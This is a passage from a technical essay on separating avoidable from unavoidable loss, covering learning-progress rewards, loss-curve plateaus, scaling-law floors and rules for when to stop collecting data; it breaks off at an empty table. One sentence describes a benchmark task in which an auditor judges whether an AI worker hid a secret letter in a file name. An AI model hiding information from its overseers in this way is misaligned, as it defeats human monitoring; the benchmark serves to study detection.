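
**reward ≥ information gain/c**

For n observations with independent Gaussian noise, c is n/2. With 1,000 observations, an information gain of 3 nats guarantees only that the reward is at least 0.006. The bound allows a large reward with a small information gain, so it doesn't prove that the two rise and fall together. Under a further condition, however, one is provably zero exactly when the other is.

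The proof assumes that the probability of the data depends on the model's parameters only through the mean squared error, and that the current parameters fit the data at least as well as the posterior does on average. It also defines the earlier error as an average over every model in the prior. LPM itself has only one dynamics model and estimates the earlier error from a short queue, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the algorithm.

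### When progress misleads

A learner can make little progress at first and much more later. Suppose the model's error on a pattern falls from 0.80 to 0.79 after the first update, because the model needs many examples to detect the pattern. The reward is 0.013, which random variation in the television's errors could easily hide. The agent may leave before learning speeds up, and the model then gets no more of the data it needs.

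Progress can also stop and start again. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, LPM's intrinsic reward gradually decayed as the agent used up the areas it could reach, then rose sharply at about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new area. The decay was a reasonable sign of saturation in the areas already explored, but not in the whole game, so stopping then would have been too soon.

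Forgetting causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent leaves the corridor after its error there has reached 0.2, and training on other places raises the corridor error to 0.6. When the agent returns and brings the error back down to 0.2, it earns a total reward of log 3, or about 1.10. It could earn rewards indefinitely by alternating between two places that it can't remember at the same time. Bhaskara and Wang point out that Schmidhuber's rewards depend only on the current observation, and argue that progress should include changes in error on everything the agent has seen. That would penalize forgetting, but calculating it directly requires retesting the model on its whole history at every step, so they approximate it with the critic.

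A designer's measure of progress can also favour slow learning over complete learning. Viteri and colleagues compare an action that reveals four unknown bits at once with one that reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. At the start, there are 16 equally likely possibilities. If the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities, revealing all four bits gives a reward of 1.875, but each of the three separate steps gives 1, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses to learn less. Information gain avoids this problem here because the first action provides four bits and the second only three.

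LPM's logarithm has a related drawback. Reducing an error from 0.0008 to 0.0004 gives the same reward, 0.69, as reducing it from 0.8 to 0.4. If a pattern has no noise, the agent may keep getting rewards for improvements too small to matter. It can therefore miss saturation as well as declare it too early.

Finally, a model may be too weak to learn a pattern that a better model could learn. For example, a television might show pictures that follow a fixed but complicated rule. If the dynamics model can't represent the rule, its error stays at 1.0 and LPM gives no reward, just as it does for random pictures. Burda and colleagues note that a weak model or missing observations can trap an agent rewarded for prediction error, just as real noise can. An agent rewarded for progress makes the opposite mistake and leaves the television. Bhaskara and Wang defend this behaviour as an efficient use of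 a limited model, since more time spent on the pattern wouldn't improve its predictions. A larger network might still learn a lot from the same pictures.

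## Does a flat loss curve mean there is nothing left to learn?

Someone training an ordinary predictor faces a similar question to the agent that watches its prediction error. They plot the loss on unseen examples against the number of training examples, and when the curve goes flat they have to decide whether more data would help. For log loss, an exact identity shows what the curve contains:

**expected loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]**

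Here p is the true probabilities of the outcomes for a given input, and q is the model's predicted probabilities. The first term, the average entropy of the true probabilities, is the aleatoric floor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss. It is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and it is zero only when the prediction matches the truth. Unlike the split into average entropy and mutual information, this split requires knowing the true probabilities.

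The loss curve shows only the sum of avoidable and unavoidable loss. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the learner forecasts 80%, the average loss is about 0.5 nats and nothing remains to be learned. The loss is about the same when the learner forecasts 61% heads for a two-headed coin, but then all of it is avoidable.

### Why a curve flattens

A loss curve can flatten for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response.

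| Cause | Example | What would lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric floor | A fair coin after thousands of flips | New kinds of input |
| Slow decay | Excess loss that halves only with ten times the data | Much more data |
| Limited capacity | A straight line fitted to y = x² | A richer class of models |
| Failed optimisation | Training that stops early or gets stuck | Longer or different training |
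| Uninformative data source | The hidden bit, with examples only from input 0 | Examples from input 1 |

Even when the loss has reached its floor, there may be more to learn from other inputs. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated text tasks whose exact probabilities can be calculated. In one, an auditor judges whether an AI worker hid a secret letter in a file name. The lowest possible error rate is 1.9% if the auditor knows the letter, 7.4% if the auditor knows only that it is one of four, and 14.5% if it is one of eight. Like the factory inspector, an auditor stuck at 14.5% needs better records to improve.

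Dai and colleagues knew the true probabilities, so they could also measure excess loss directly. They gave two models up to 50 labelled examples of peer-review decisions. One model's excess loss fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, while the other's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. A loss curve may therefore stop improving because of how a particular model uses the data, rather than because of what the data contain.

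Some flat curves also start falling again. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves for standard classifiers on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or improved faster after a slower stretch. The share was 28% for simple neural networks and under 2% for decision trees. Sometimes the error dropped suddenly after a stretch with little improvement. *Grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after its progress seems to have stopped, is an extreme example. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the plateau can last 100 to 1,000 times as long as the phase before it. Part of the jump can come from the choice of metric, since accuracy may stay flat while the predicted probabilities gradually improve.

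A model is not at the floor if another predictor reaches a lower expected loss with the same inputs. But failing to find a better predictor doesn't show that the model is at the floor, because several models may get stuck at the same loss for a shared reason.

### Images with known probabilities

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two parts of the loss on realistic images by using generated images instead of real ones. The images come from normalizing flows, networks that turn random noise into images by reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a flow can also calculate the probability density of any image. Khorasani and colleagues trained a separate flow for each class and generated labelled images from them. They then used Bayes' rule to find the probability that an image belongs to each class. From these probabilities, they could calculate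 both the floor and a classifier's excess loss.

One set of flows learned from about 15,000 photographs of animal faces in three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals). For these flows, the floor was 0.012 nats, and even the best classifier would get 0.23% of images wrong. Another set learned from ImageNet-64, a collection of small photographs in 1,000 classes. Its floor was 0.10 nats, and the best classifier would get 4.0% of images wrong.

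They then trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer on different numbers of generated animal faces. The table gives the excess losses for both networks and the total loss for ResNet-18, calculated by adding the floor to its excess loss.

| Training images | ResNet-18 excess (nats) | ResNet-18 total (nats) | Vision transformer excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.172 | 0.131 |
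| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.141 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.117 |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that excess loss keeps shrinking as a power law even when total loss seems to have levelled off, because by then the floor makes up most of the total. That can happen, but these results don't show it. At 40,000 images, ResNet-18's excess loss is still more than twice the floor. Between 10,000 and 40,000 images, the excess fell by 21% and the total by 16%, so anyone watching the total would have seen most of the improvement.

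The vision transformer is a better example of a misleading plateau. Its excess loss barely changed after the first 100 images and ended at nearly ten times the floor. Khorasani and colleagues say that the transformer and ResNet-18 reached similar total losses with plenty of data, but by the identity the transformer's total was 0.129 nats, more than three times ResNet-18's. Even without knowing the true probabilities, ResNet-18's lower loss would prove that the transformer hadn't reached the floor. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the stall to the lack of pretraining, which is plausible because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, but they didn't test a pretrained transformer for comparison.

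The rates of decline are also hard to reconcile. If excess loss is proportional to N⁻ᵅ, where N is the number of images, the first and last rows for ResNet-18 give an α of about 0.30, so halving the excess would take ten times as much data. For the larger ResNet-50, Khorasani and colleagues report an α of 0.039, so halving it would take about 50 million times as much. They don't explain the difference. If the smaller exponent is right, the curve would look flat in practice even though most of the loss was avoidable.

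On ImageNet-64, excess loss levelled off between about 2,000 and 10,000 images and then fell again. For MobileNet, a compact network, it rose over this range before falling. The reported exponents for three of the other networks were between 0.018 and 0.027. ConvNeXt's was 0.003, with an uncertainty of the same size, so there is little evidence that ConvNeXt was improving.

Some of the remaining error may come from too little training. After training on 50,000 animal faces, five networks misclassified between 2.0% and 3.0% of images, roughly ten times the minimum possible error rate. Khorasani and colleagues say that this gap closes with more training, which would mean that the cause is incomplete optimisation rather than a shortage of data. Giving the networks each image's class probabilities instead of a single label also improved accuracy at four of five dataset sizes, by up to about one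 percentage point.

A curve can also look finished because of where the data come from. In one test, networks trained on 5,000 animal faces with heavy added noise scored 98.0% on other noisy images but only 76.9% on clean ones, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on clean images. Someone who tested only on noisy images would have seen little room for improvement. Changing the mix of classes to 70%, 20% and 10% had little effect, and accuracy on clean images was still 97.4%.

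The 0.012-nat floor for the animal faces depends partly on a smoothing setting, and so do the excess losses. Khorasani and colleagues smoothed these class probabilities with a temperature of 500, which normally means dividing the log-densities by 500 before applying Bayes' rule. If an image's log-density is 2,000 higher under the cat flow than under the dog flow, the probability of "dog" is effectively zero without smoothing but about 1.8% with it. For ImageNet-64 the temperature was 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

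Khorasani and colleagues suggest that people training on real data watch ensemble disagreement instead of the loss. But in Young's ensembles, disagreement vanished while the excess loss it should measure remained. A direct estimate of the loss floor would be more useful.

### Estimating the floor from labels

When several people label each input, we can estimate the floor from the spread of their answers. Most research on estimating the floor concerns the Bayes error, which is the floor under zero-one loss. If an input has probability p of a "yes", the best classifier is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of that smaller probability over all inputs.

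Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give an example where this estimate must be wrong. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and everything else, and estimated the Bayes error from people's labels in CIFAR-10H. The estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate of a vision transformer, but no classifier can do better than the true Bayes error, except by chance on a finite test set. They explain that the people saw shrunken images, whereas the official labels effectively came from the full-sized originals. The estimate measured how confusing the small images were to people, not how well those images determine the official label. Paplhám and colleagues used the CIFAR-10H labels as the true probabilities when they calculated excess loss, so their results concern how well networks predict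 people's answers.

Having few labels per input causes the opposite error. If people would split evenly on a photograph, two labels agree half the time and make it seem unambiguous, so the estimated error averages 25% instead of 50%. Ushio and colleagues prove that with fifty labels per photograph, this bias is at most 0.28 percentage points on the animal task, whereas an earlier bound allowed a bias of 56 points. The new bound is still more than five times the vision transformer's error rate.

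Calibration doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. Suppose, as in the X-ray example, that half the cases are clearly positive and half are clearly negative. A labeller who gives every case a 50% chance of being positive is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the true value is zero. Ushio and colleagues sort the inputs by people's estimated probabilities, then use one official label per input to find the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease in that order. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the Bayes error if people rank the inputs correctly, even if their probabilities are wrong. On CIFAR-10, this estimate was much more reasonable than the raw one.

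Most datasets have only one label per input, so nearest-neighbour methods use the label of the most similar input as a substitute for a second one. If the two inputs have the same probability of a "yes", their labels disagree as often as two independent labels for the same input would, and the rate of disagreement gives the correct Bayes error. But if the nearest neighbour is quite different, the labels may disagree because the inputs differ. The method then counts disagreement caused by a shortage of data as noise and overestimates the Bayes error.

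*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared estimation methods in simulations with known Bayes errors and found nearest-neighbour methods the most accurate overall. These methods needed at least 1,000 examples per class to get a 95% confidence range narrower than five percentage points, and 2,500 when each example had only four features. Dai and colleagues tested two such methods on their peer-review and credit-risk tasks, where each case has more than a dozen features. Even with 4,000 examples, the estimated range for the Bayes error often lay entirely above the true value, especially when the true value was low. Someone relying on these estimates could stop collecting data while there was still plenty to learn.

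### The constant in a scaling law

For large language models, researchers usually estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a scaling law such as

**L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

where L is the loss, N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. The other five numbers come from the fit. As both N and D grow, the loss approaches the constant E. Google DeepMind's researchers introduced this form in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats their usual reading of E as the entropy of natural text, which no model could remove.

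A small example shows how a fit can find a floor that doesn't exist. Suppose the true loss is 1 nat with 1,000 examples and falls in proportion to n⁻⁰·⁰⁵, with no floor. Someone measures it at five dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000, assumes an exponent of 0.15, and chooses the constant and scale that fit best. The result is

**0.595 + 0.410 × (n/1,000)⁻⁰·¹⁵**

| Examples | True loss | Fitted loss |
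|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 30,000 | 0.844 | 0.841 |
| 100,000 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.501 | 0.647 |

The fitted curve is within 0.8% of the truth at all five sizes, but it puts the floor at 0.595 nats when the true floor is zero. With perfect measurements, also fitting the exponent would give the correct floor. With random errors of about 1% in each measurement, these five points wouldn't be enough to tell the two curves apart reliably.

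Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, found the same problem on a larger scale. He fitted a power law plus a constant to simulated curves with a true floor of zero, using about as many points as a typical published curve. The fitted floor made up from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. In 117 published curves relating error to resources such as computation and model size, the fitted floor's median share of the error was 96%. A fitted floor that large is weak evidence of a real one, because curves with no floor can produce it too, though those systems may still have had one.

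In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much the forecasts from such fits can vary. A higher constant with a steeper power law can match the data about as well as a lower constant with a shallower one. On four published sets of training runs, they looked for fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure found, then extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. But on simulated data, the estimates from two fits, both within 1% of the best possible score, still differed by a factor of 75.

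Even a precise constant may include more than the aleatoric floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fit a separate curve for each model size and find that the constant changes with size. With the size fixed, more data can't remove the error caused by the model's limited capacity, so the constant includes that error. If researchers fix the dataset and vary the model, the constant includes error from the limited data instead. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) fits a constant to 18 runs with six model sizes and interprets it as about 2.30 bits of irreducible uncertainty for each hidden measurement. Every run used 200,000 cells, so some of those bits might disappear with more cells.

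Leaving out the constant isn't a solution. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six language models without it, the exponent fell by almost half and the fit was much worse. They also trained networks on random walks, in which each step depends only on the current position. The walk's entropy is the true floor on the loss, and a learner that counts transitions should have an excess loss above it proportional to 1/D. No such process is known for natural text, and Barkeshli and colleagues argue that its entropy therefore has no intrinsic definition.

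Estimates of the lowest possible loss on text vary. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates how the losses of four families of language models fall as the models see more of the preceding text. On the same collection of web pages, the estimated limits range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character. A text source has only one such limit, so at least some of this variation must come from the models or the fits. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for text converge extremely slowly, which makes a true limit hard to distinguish from the effect of a finite sample.

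The lowest loss any model has reached is a safer number, but only an upper bound on the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte, and repeats its calculations with 0.638, the loss of the best model it measured. That model still has 0.044 bits to gain, or 7% of its loss, if the floor is 0.593, but by definition has nothing to gain if the floor is 0.638. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) used the lowest observed loss as the irreducible error when a curve fit failed, which makes the best model appear to have nothing left to learn even if it could still improve.

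A better check is to predict the loss of a larger run before training it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. In the small example, the fit predicts a loss of 0.741 nats with a million examples, but the actual loss would be 0.708. At about 33 million examples, the loss would fall below the supposed floor. The five original measurements alone would give little reason to doubt that floor.

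## How can a learner decide when to stop collecting data?

In decision theory, a learner should stop collecting data when the expected benefit of more data is less than its cost. The learner therefore can't decide based only on how far its loss is above the aleatoric floor. It may be right to stop while it still has a lot to learn, or to continue when it already knows nearly everything.

### What is one more flip worth?

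After n flips, the newcomer to the coin has about 1/(2n) nats of epistemic uncertainty, which is also the excess loss it should expect on each prediction. One more flip lowers this by about 1/(2n²). Suppose the newcomer will go on to make 10,000 predictions, each nat of loss costs $1, and each practice flip costs $0.50. The next flip is then worth

**10,000/(2n²) = 5,000/n² dollars**

This falls to $0.50 at n = 100, so the newcomer should stop after about 100 flips. The table shows the total cost of stopping at different points.

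| Flips | Cost of flips | Cost of remaining excess loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | $500 | $505 |
| 50 | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 200 | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $5 | $505 |

Stopping at half or twice the best number of samples adds only 25% to the total, so a rough estimate of that number is often good enough.

For a smooth model with d parameters, the excess loss is about d/(2n). If the learner will make N predictions, a nat costs v and an example costs c, the best number of examples is

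**n = √(dNv/(2c))**

With ten parameters and the same prices, the learner should collect about 316 examples. Its excess loss will then be about 0.016 nats per prediction, three times as high as for the coin. On a harder problem, a learner should collect more data but also stop at a higher excess loss.

The aleatoric floor doesn't appear in this formula because the learner incurs that part of the loss whether or not it collects another example. The common advice to stop once aleatoric uncertainty dominates is therefore only a rough guide. After six flips that split evenly, epistemic uncertainty makes up 8.5% of the newcomer's total, but at the prices above, the seventh flip is still worth about $62 and costs $0.50. If the newcomer had only ten predictions to make, the first flip would be worth $0.57 and the second $0.31, so it should stop after one flip, even though 21% of its uncertainty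 would still be epistemic.

The same calculation works for neural networks if someone can measure their excess loss. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs, going from 2,000 to 3,000 labels lowered the average excess loss from 2.19 to 1.58 nats. If a network will make 10,000 predictions and each nat of loss costs $1 per prediction, those thousand labels would be worth about $6,060. Between 10,000 and 45,000 labels, the excess loss fell from 0.59 to 0.34 nats, so each thousand labels was worth about $73 on average. If a label costs $0.10, buying more stops being worthwhile somewhere in that range, with at least a third of a nat of avoidable loss remaining. The $73 figure is approximate because the network with 45,000 labels also used a different training procedure.

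### When the next observation is worth nothing

A learner that judges only the next observation can stop too early. Suppose the newcomer has seen two heads and no tails, and is rewarded only for correctly guessing which side will come up next. It guesses heads. One more flip can't change that guess, since heads would still be more likely even after a tail. After two tails, the sides would be equally likely, so switching would gain nothing. After three tails, the chance of tails would be 4/7, so the newcomer should switch.

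The newcomer gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/20, and switching its guess after seeing them would raise its chance of being right by 1/7. Three flips therefore raise its chance of being right by an average of 1/140 per guess. If the newcomer will make 10,000 guesses and earn $1 for each correct one, three flips are worth about $71 and cost $1.50, even though the first flip alone is worth nothing. A learner should stop only when no batch of any size is worth its cost.

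*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends estimating the expected reduction in uncertainty from a limited batch of data, rather than trying to calculate the reduction from an infinite amount. For exact Bayesian updating, this quantity is the expected value of sample information, which Raiffa and Schlaifer described in 1961.

The learner has to estimate this quantity from simulated data, and often has to replace its real training procedure with an approximation that takes less compute. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the errors from both are likely to grow with batch size. Small batches are therefore easier to simulate accurately, but they may miss benefits that appear only after several observations.

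### Waiting for the test error to settle

Most practical rules avoid simulating future data and check whether recent data made a difference. Danesh, Annamaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced-order structure-property linkages for stochastic metamaterials*, trained a model to predict the stiffness of materials from the pattern of holes in them. In each round, they added the design with the most uncertain prediction to the training set. Their rule was to stop when

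**the average of |new error − old error| / old error over the last Q rounds < ε**

where the error is the average error on test designs, and the user chooses Q and ε. Training on about 0.61% of the designs gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the full set.

The CIFAR-10 networks from Paplhám and colleagues illustrate why the rule averages over several rounds. The networks misclassified 16.5% of test photographs with 7,000 labels and 16.2% with 8,000, a relative change of 1.8%. With Q = 1 and ε = 5%, the rule would have stopped collection at 8,000 labels, but another thousand lowered the error to 13.3%. With Q = 3, the average change never fell below 7.6%, so collection would have continued to at least 10,000 labels.

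Even with averaging, the learner can make the opposite mistake and keep collecting data without improving. If the error alternates between 10% and 11% by chance, the average relative change is about 9.5%, because the formula counts rises as well as falls.

Monitoring the test error can also take more data than training does. Danesh and colleagues had already simulated the stiffness of all 52,885 designs and kept a fifth of them for testing, so their test set required no extra simulations. In a new project, a test set of that size would need over thirty times as many simulations as the roughly 320 they used for training.

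Test error may also stop falling because the new labels are poor. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) paid nine or ten online workers to label 3,000 texts in each of three collections. On average, the workers were right 74% of the time on news articles, 79% on consumer complaints and 56% on film plots. The researchers then trained a language model on 500 correct labels and added workers' labels over ten rounds, using eight methods to choose them.

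On the news articles, a model that already had 500 correct labels gained almost nothing from the workers' labels, but accuracy rose when Totakura and colleagues began with only 50 or 100. They warn that extra labels may even reduce accuracy, and report that nobody has studied automatic stopping rules for annotators who make mistakes. In practice, people usually keep collecting labels until the budget runs out.

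Having several workers label the same text tended to work better than choosing one worker for each text, although no method was best on all three collections. But every worker gave the wrong answer for 89 of the 3,000 news articles, so voting could not have corrected those labels.

### Rules that need no test labels

In 2009, Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker proposed stopping when a model's predictions become stable. After each round, the learner predicts labels for a fixed set of unlabelled inputs and compares them with its previous predictions. If one class is very common, two models will often agree by chance, so the comparison uses Cohen's kappa:

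**(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two successive models agree on 990 of 1,000 inputs. If both divide the inputs evenly between two classes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.98. If both assign 90% of the inputs to one class, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.94.

Stable predictions can still be wrong. In Young's hidden-bit problem, a Bayesian learner predicts 50% for input 1 no matter how many examples it sees from input 0, so a rule that ends data collection once predictions are stable would end it immediately. The learner should stop collecting examples from input 0, but it should not conclude that no data can help.

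Other rules calculate an upper limit on how much new data could change the expected error, as Ishibashi and Hino proposed in 2020. A simple limit of this kind applies to a learner that predicts with one model drawn at random from its posterior, if its loss is always between 0 and 1. An update can change its expected loss by at most

**√(KL/2)**

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old posteriors. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the next flip produces an average divergence of about 0.0005 nats, which gives a limit of about 0.016. Under squared error, the actual improvement is only about 0.0000005. A learner that waited for this limit to fall below 0.001 would need about 250,000 flips. Such a limit protects against stopping too early, but a loose one can waste a lot of data.

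A fourth approach is to stop when estimated epistemic uncertainty falls below a threshold. For the coin at $0.50 a flip, the right threshold is 0.005 nats, which is the excess loss that remains after 100 flips. In linear regression with known noise, the learner can calculate the stopping point before seeing any outcomes, because the epistemic variance doesn't depend on them. The Gaussian process that Danesh and colleagues used has the same property once its settings are fixed.

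The threshold is only as reliable as the model it is applied to. For example, the flat line fitted to y = x² would pass most thresholds after 1,000 examples, even though its error is avoidable.

### Stopping once the choice is clear

A learner that only needs to choose between options can often stop while much of its epistemic uncertainty remains. Suppose it wants the coin that lands heads more often. One coin has landed heads 90 times in 100 flips, and the other 10 times in 30. The learner is about three times as uncertain about the second coin (0.015 nats against 0.005), but that coin is almost certainly worse, so more flips would improve the estimate of its bias without changing the choice.

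Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the levers, or arms, of slot machines. A typical rule stops collecting data once the learner reaches a chosen level of confidence that one option is the best. This can require far too much data when the options are nearly equal. If two coins land heads 50.0% and 50.1% of the time, the learner needs about 1.35 million flips of each to have an even chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Yet if the learner will then flip its chosen coin 10,000 times and earn $1 per head, choosing the wrong coin costs only $10 on average.

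Comparing expected gains with losses also shows when an agent should try an option that seems worse. The agent with two doors knew that the left one always paid 1, and expected the right one to pay 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a single visit would reveal the right door's average. That visit lowers the expected payment by 0.5, but being able to switch doors adds about 0.2 on average to the payment from each later choice. If the agent will choose a door at least three more times after that visit, it should try the right one.

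In *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) apply similar reasoning to estimate the chance that a fault will make a power grid unstable under varying wind, sunshine and demand. For each set of conditions, a slow simulation gives a stability margin. This margin is the extra time the grid could tolerate a fault, and a negative value means instability. A Gaussian process predicts the margin for conditions they haven't simulated.

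To estimate the chance of instability, they only need to know whether each margin is above or below zero. The learner therefore picks conditions whose predicted margin is close to zero, measured in standard deviations. If the prediction is 0.02 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.02, its sign has a 16% chance of being wrong. A prediction of 0.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1 is five times as uncertain, but its sign is almost certainly right, so the learner would learn little about the chance of instability by simulating those conditions.

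Liu and colleagues stop running simulations when their estimate of the chance of instability converges. They needed hundreds of simulations, compared with the 100,000 they suggest for random sampling when about 1% of conditions are unstable. Convergence would be a poor reason to stop if conditions were chosen at random, because 100 simulations would have a 37% chance of including no unstable conditions, and the estimate could stay at zero for many rounds. Choosing conditions near the predicted boundary reduces this risk because the learner can search for instability before it has found any.

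### Which labels are worth buying?

How much the next label helps also depends on which input the learner chooses. If it chooses badly, its error may level off while more useful examples remain unlabelled. One strategy is to choose the inputs with the highest excess loss, where the learner seems to have the most to gain. Two recent experiments tested this strategy using true excess loss, which a learner can't normally know, and led to apparently opposite conclusions.

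Khorasani and colleagues compared ways to choose which images to label, using generated ImageNet-64 images with known class probabilities. With the same number of labels, choosing images by true excess loss improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by the entropy of the network's prediction. Choosing by excess loss also needed 47.8% fewer labels than choosing by entropy to reach the same intermediate accuracy, and it did better than random choice.

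Paplhám and colleagues tested the idea on seven collections of real photographs, using the proportions of people's labels as the true probabilities. When the learner received only the most common label for each photograph it chose, choosing by excess loss gave a lower average accuracy than choosing at random on six of the seven. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, did better than excess loss in 79 of the 81 comparisons between them on these photographs.

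Part of the explanation is probably that the label records only the most common answer. Suppose 55% of people say a photograph shows one species and 45% say another, while the network gives the first species a probability of 99%. The excess loss is 1.39 nats, so the learner would give this label high priority. But the label would be the first species, which the network already predicts, so it can't correct the network's overconfidence. On the generated images, the best possible classifier would be wrong only 4% of the time, so a high excess loss more often means that the network favours the wrong class, which a label can correct.

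The results fit this explanation. When the learner saw only the most common label, choosing by excess loss changed average accuracy by −7.4% to +0.5% relative to random choice. When it saw the full proportions of people's answers, the range was −2.8% to +1.4%. The more detailed labels removed most of the disadvantage, but excess loss still wasn't clearly better than random choice.

Another reason is that excess loss describes a single input, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions everywhere. Suppose the network has an excess loss of 3 nats on an unusual kind of photograph that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, and 0.1 nats on a common kind that makes up a fifth. Removing the first error lowers the average loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing the second lowers it by 0.02. The best single label to buy is the one with the largest expected error reduction, a measure that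 Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001:

**expected excess loss over all inputs now − expected excess loss after retraining with the new label**

Calculating this exactly means retraining the model for every candidate and every label it might receive. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an alternative that takes less computation, which is to estimate how much a label would reveal about the outcomes the learner will have to predict, rather than about the model's parameters.

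The number of labels a learner can collect also matters. Paplhám and colleagues reported accuracy averaged over eight rounds of label collection and accuracy after the last round. The table gives both for queries that revealed only the most common label.

| Dataset | Average, random | Average, excess loss | Final, random | Final, excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3% | 60.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
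| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 82.9% | 85.5% |

Choosing by excess loss had a lower average than random choice on six datasets, but by the end it had overtaken random choice on four of them. Khorasani and colleagues saw a similar pattern on generated animal faces, where accuracy dipped at first and then recovered, although all their methods finished at about 97–98%. Difficult examples seem to be more useful once a network has learned the easier ones. A learner that judged this method after a few rounds might abandon it just before it began to help.

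The task also matters. When Paplhám and colleagues trained models to predict how old people look in photographs, choosing by true excess loss beat random choice for all 14 methods they tested. For a deep ensemble, it lowered the average error from 6.32 to 6.12 years, and choosing by the ensemble's own epistemic estimate lowered it slightly further, to 6.09 years.

In practice, a learner can only estimate its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and separating the two estimates may not help it choose which examples to label. On CIFAR-10, choosing examples at random gave an average accuracy of 77.6%. With Monte Carlo dropout on the same kind of network, choosing by the epistemic estimate gave 78.6%, by the aleatoric estimate 78.8%, and by their total 78.7%.

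### Stopping too early or too late

A learner that misestimates its epistemic uncertainty stops at the wrong time. For the coin at $0.50 a flip, a learner that overestimates the value of every flip by a factor of k makes √k times the right number of flips. It stops after 10 flips if its estimates are a hundred times too small and after 1,000 if they are a hundred times too large. Either way, its total cost is about $505 instead of $100. Young's linear ensembles could be wrong by this much in either direction, depending on the scale of their starting weights.

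Epistemic collapse can prevent a learner from buying a label worth far more than its price. In the hidden-bit problem with 10% noise, the true epistemic uncertainty at input 1 is 0.368 nats, but Young's trained ensembles estimated it at only 0.00035. Suppose a learner will make 10,000 predictions at input 1, each nat of loss costs $1, and a label there costs $5. The ensembles' estimate implies that all future labels together are worth at most $3.50, so the learner buys none. But the first label would lower the expected excess loss from 0.368 to 0.146 nats per prediction, which is worth about $2,220 in total.

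Mistaking noise for ignorance can instead keep a learner from ever stopping. Suppose a learner counts just 1% of a fair coin's randomness as epistemic. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty then never falls below 0.0069 nats, so with the threshold at 0.005 it keeps flipping forever. Such a small error matters because the true epistemic uncertainty is also small by the time the learner should stop. The learner can avoid this by measuring how much the estimate fell over the last batch, since a constant error cancels out of the difference. The same cancellation happens for agents rewarded for learning progress.

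A fixed accuracy target causes the same problem if it is higher than the inputs allow, because the learner cannot reach it however many examples it collects.

### From diagnosis to action

Stopping is only one option when more of the same data no longer helps. The table lists the main diagnoses, the evidence that would support each, and what to do next.

| Diagnosis | Supporting evidence | Action |
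|---|---|---|
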